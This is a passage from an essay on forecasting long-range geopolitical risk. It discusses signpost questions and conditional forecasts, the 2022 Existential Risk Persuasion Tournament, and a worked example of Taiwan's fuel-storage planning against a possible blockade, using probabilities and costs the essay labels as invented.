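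This resembles the old military practice of watching for warning signs such as troop movements, but Scoblic and Tetlock think it has several advantages. The wording of the questions settles in advance what counts as a sign. Asking varied questions protects analysts from seizing on one event that fits a story they already believe. This matters because people are bad at spotting important events as they happen. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged which ones would matter to history. Most usefully, analysts can learn from changes in the forecasts before the questions are resolved. If good forecasters go from a 10% to a 20% chance that China will take the island, the navy has a warning before any ships move.

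Their sample questions also show that good ones are hard to choose. Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Both answers were "no", but they are weak evidence about 2050, because 10% growth was very unlikely even for a China on its way to triumph. A useful question would have different answers in the rival futures. The television question has another flaw. In March 2025 the US government put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave, so Chinese television could come out ahead without China becoming any stronger.

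Poast, writing about forecasts in general, argues that policymakers gain from knowing *why* an event could occur, and that a good theory gives conditional answers, such as "yes if this, no if that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters give a blockade of Taiwan a 30% chance by 2045. That figure alone doesn't help a minister decide what to do. It is more useful to know that the forecasters put the chance at 20% if American forces stay in the region and 45% if they leave, and that they see a 40% chance of withdrawal. The overall figure is the same (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45% = 30%), but the minister can see what might change the risk.

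The gap between 20% and 45% wouldn't measure the effect of American forces leaving if they would leave mainly because relations with China had already collapsed or improved. To measure that effect, forecasters have to estimate what would happen if the government withdrew the troops for some unrelated reason, such as cost.

### Checking a long forecast before its date

The largest attempt to find out whose forecasts to trust without waiting until 2045 is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran in 2022. Karger and colleagues describe the result. The 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and most of the others specialists in particular risks, answered questions with deadlines from 2024 to 2100.

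The specialists' median forecast was a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 9%. For nuclear weapons alone, the medians were 8% and 4%. Participants received rewards for good arguments, but the gap between the groups hardly closed.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers, and the institute scored them. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relation to how worried forecasters were about the rest of the century, so the scores didn't show which group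 to believe about 2100.

Near-term questions often fail to settle a long dispute because the two camps barely disagree about them. Suppose pessimists give a typical near-term question a 30% chance of "yes" and optimists give it 25%. Starting from even odds, it would take roughly 460 independent questions to become 95% sure that the pessimists were right, if they were. If the two camps said 60% and 20%, about eight questions would be enough. Tournament organisers should therefore first ask each side which events in the next three years would surprise it but not its opponents.

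Some checks don't require knowing the answers. In the 2022 tournament, participants also predicted what the other group would forecast, and the organisers rewarded accurate predictions. This tests whether people understand the opposing view, but both sides could understand each other and still be wrong.

The other check is to watch how a forecast changes over time. Someone who gives a blockade of Taiwan a 30% chance between now and the end of 2045 implies a risk of about 1.9% a year. If five years pass with no blockade and no important news, the forecast should fall to about 23%, because only 14 years remain. A forecaster who still says 30% at the end of 2031 has raised their estimate of the yearly risk to 2.5%, and should be able to explain why.

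### The Taiwan Strait to 2045

The Taiwan Strait suits this method because it appears on lists of flashpoints every year and nobody can predict when a war there would start. The probabilities and costs in the following example are invented.

Taiwan's government has to decide now how much fuel the island should be able to store, because storage tanks take years to build and last for decades. Taiwan imports more than nine-tenths of its energy, all of it by sea, so a blockade could cause blackouts within weeks.

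Some things are nearly fixed. The strait will still be about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and almost all the Taiwanese who will be aged 20 to 40 in 2045 have already been born. The two uncertainties that matter most for fuel are whether China will use force and whether the two governments will reach a political agreement. They lead to three futures, worded so that exactly one will come true.

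| Future by the end of 2045 | What counts | One story of how it could happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade or attack | China stops most ships bound for Taiwan for at least 14 days in a row, or kills at least 100 people in an attack on Taiwan or its forces | In 2034 the coast guard starts inspecting tankers after a disputed election, and the inspections grow into a five-week blockade | 30% |
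| Standoff | No blockade or attack, and no agreement | Military pressure rises and falls for 19 years because leaders on both sides fear the cost of war and of concessions | 60% |
| Agreement | No blockade or attack, and both governments sign a document that settles Taiwan's status or postpones the question for at least ten years | During a recession in the 2030s, they agree to leave the question open until 2065 in return for trade and limits on forces | 10% |

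The probabilities apply to the definitions in the second column. Each story is much less likely than an event that fits its definition, because a blockade could start in many other years and for many other reasons.

The table below lists four dated questions for each future. The last two columns give the chance of a "yes" if that future is on its way and if it isn't. A final version would also name the source used to settle each answer.

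| Future | Question | If coming | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade or attack | Will China require ships bound for Taiwan to clear Chinese customs first, by 31 December 2028? | 50% | 10% |
| | Will China's coast guard board at least ten merchant ships bound for Taiwan's main island within 30 days, by 31 December 2029? | 45% | 5% |
| | Will the Joint War Committee, a London insurers' body that lists dangerous waters, list Taiwan's ports by 31 December 2029? | 50% | 15% |
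| | Will Taiwan's defence ministry count at least twice as many Chinese military flights in its air defence zone in 2029 as in 2025? | 45% | 20% |
| Standoff | Will trade between Taiwan and China in 2029 be within 25% of its 2025 value? | 60% | 35% |
| | Will scheduled passenger flights link Taiwan and mainland China on 31 December 2029? | 95% | 80% |
| | Will 2028 pass without a death from fire between the two sides' forces? | 98% | 90% |
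| | Will at least eight states have full diplomatic relations with Taiwan on 31 December 2030? | 70% | 50% |
| Agreement | Will the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese party that favours closer ties with Beijing, win the presidential election of January 2028? | 65% | 40% |
| | Will the heads of the two governments' offices for cross-strait affairs meet in person by 31 December 2029? | 60% | 20% |
| | Will the two sides' semi-official negotiating bodies sign a new agreement by 31 December 2030? | 50% | 10% |
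| | Will Taiwan's defence ministry count less than half as many Chinese military flights in its zone in 2030 as in 2025? | 45% | 10% |

The customs question shows how the cluster works. China has a 50% chance of introducing the rule if a blockade or attack is coming and a 10% chance if not, so the overall chance before any news is 22% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%). If China introduces the rule, the same updating that forecasters use for troop movements raises the chance of a blockade or attack from 30% to 68%. If the deadline passes without the rule, the chance falls to 19%. Analysts can also update before the answer is known. If good forecasters double their estimate for the rule to 44%, the chance of a blockade or attack rises to about 41%.

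Signs of a standoff are much weaker evidence. If passenger flights are still running at the end of 2029, the chance of a standoff rises only from 60% to 64%, because flights would probably still be running a few years before a blockade too. Analysts also cannot simply add up the evidence from a cluster of signs. A customs rule, boardings and higher insurance risk would probably arrive together, so three "yes" answers would be weaker evidence than three independent signs.

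#### Choosing a plan

The government has three plans. The *lean* plan adds no storage and relies on a forecast that China won't impose a blockade. The *crash* plan builds four months' worth of storage as fast as possible and relies on a forecast that China will impose one. The *staged* plan builds six weeks' worth, buys land for more, and expands if the chance of a blockade or attack passes 40%. The table gives the total cost of each plan in billions of dollars, including the damage that a blockade would do.

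| Plan | Agreement | Standoff | Blockade or attack | Average at the chances above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 0 | 0 | 150 | 45 |
| Staged | 12 | 12 | 70 | 29 |
| Crash | 40 | 40 | 60 | 46 |

The staged plan is never more than $12 billion worse than the best choice, though it isn't the cheapest in any future. The lean plan could be $90 billion worse and the crash plan $40 billion worse. These gaps are the regret that Wack measured with his phantom scenarios.

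The government still needs probabilities, but only rough ones. The staged plan has the lowest average cost as long as the chance of a blockade or attack is between 13% and 74%. Officials who say 20% and officials who say 60% can support the same plan, and they need to settle their argument only if somebody makes a good case for a figure outside that range. The government can also use probabilities as signposts. In the customs example, a change in the forecast was enough to push the risk past 40%, so the government would start expanding its storage before China had announced anything. If that proved a false alarm and a standoff followed, the expansion would add $8 billion, and the staged plan would still cost half as much as the crash plan.

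The result depends heavily on whether China would bomb the tanks, which the blockade story leaves out. If it did so in half of the futures with a blockade or attack, and the stored fuel saved nothing in those cases, the staged plan would cost an average of $120 billion in that column instead of $70 billion. It would then beat the lean plan only if the chance of a blockade or attack were above 29%, barely below the 30% that the example assumed. Before buying more fuel, the government should therefore find out how much it would cost to bury the tanks or spread them around the island.
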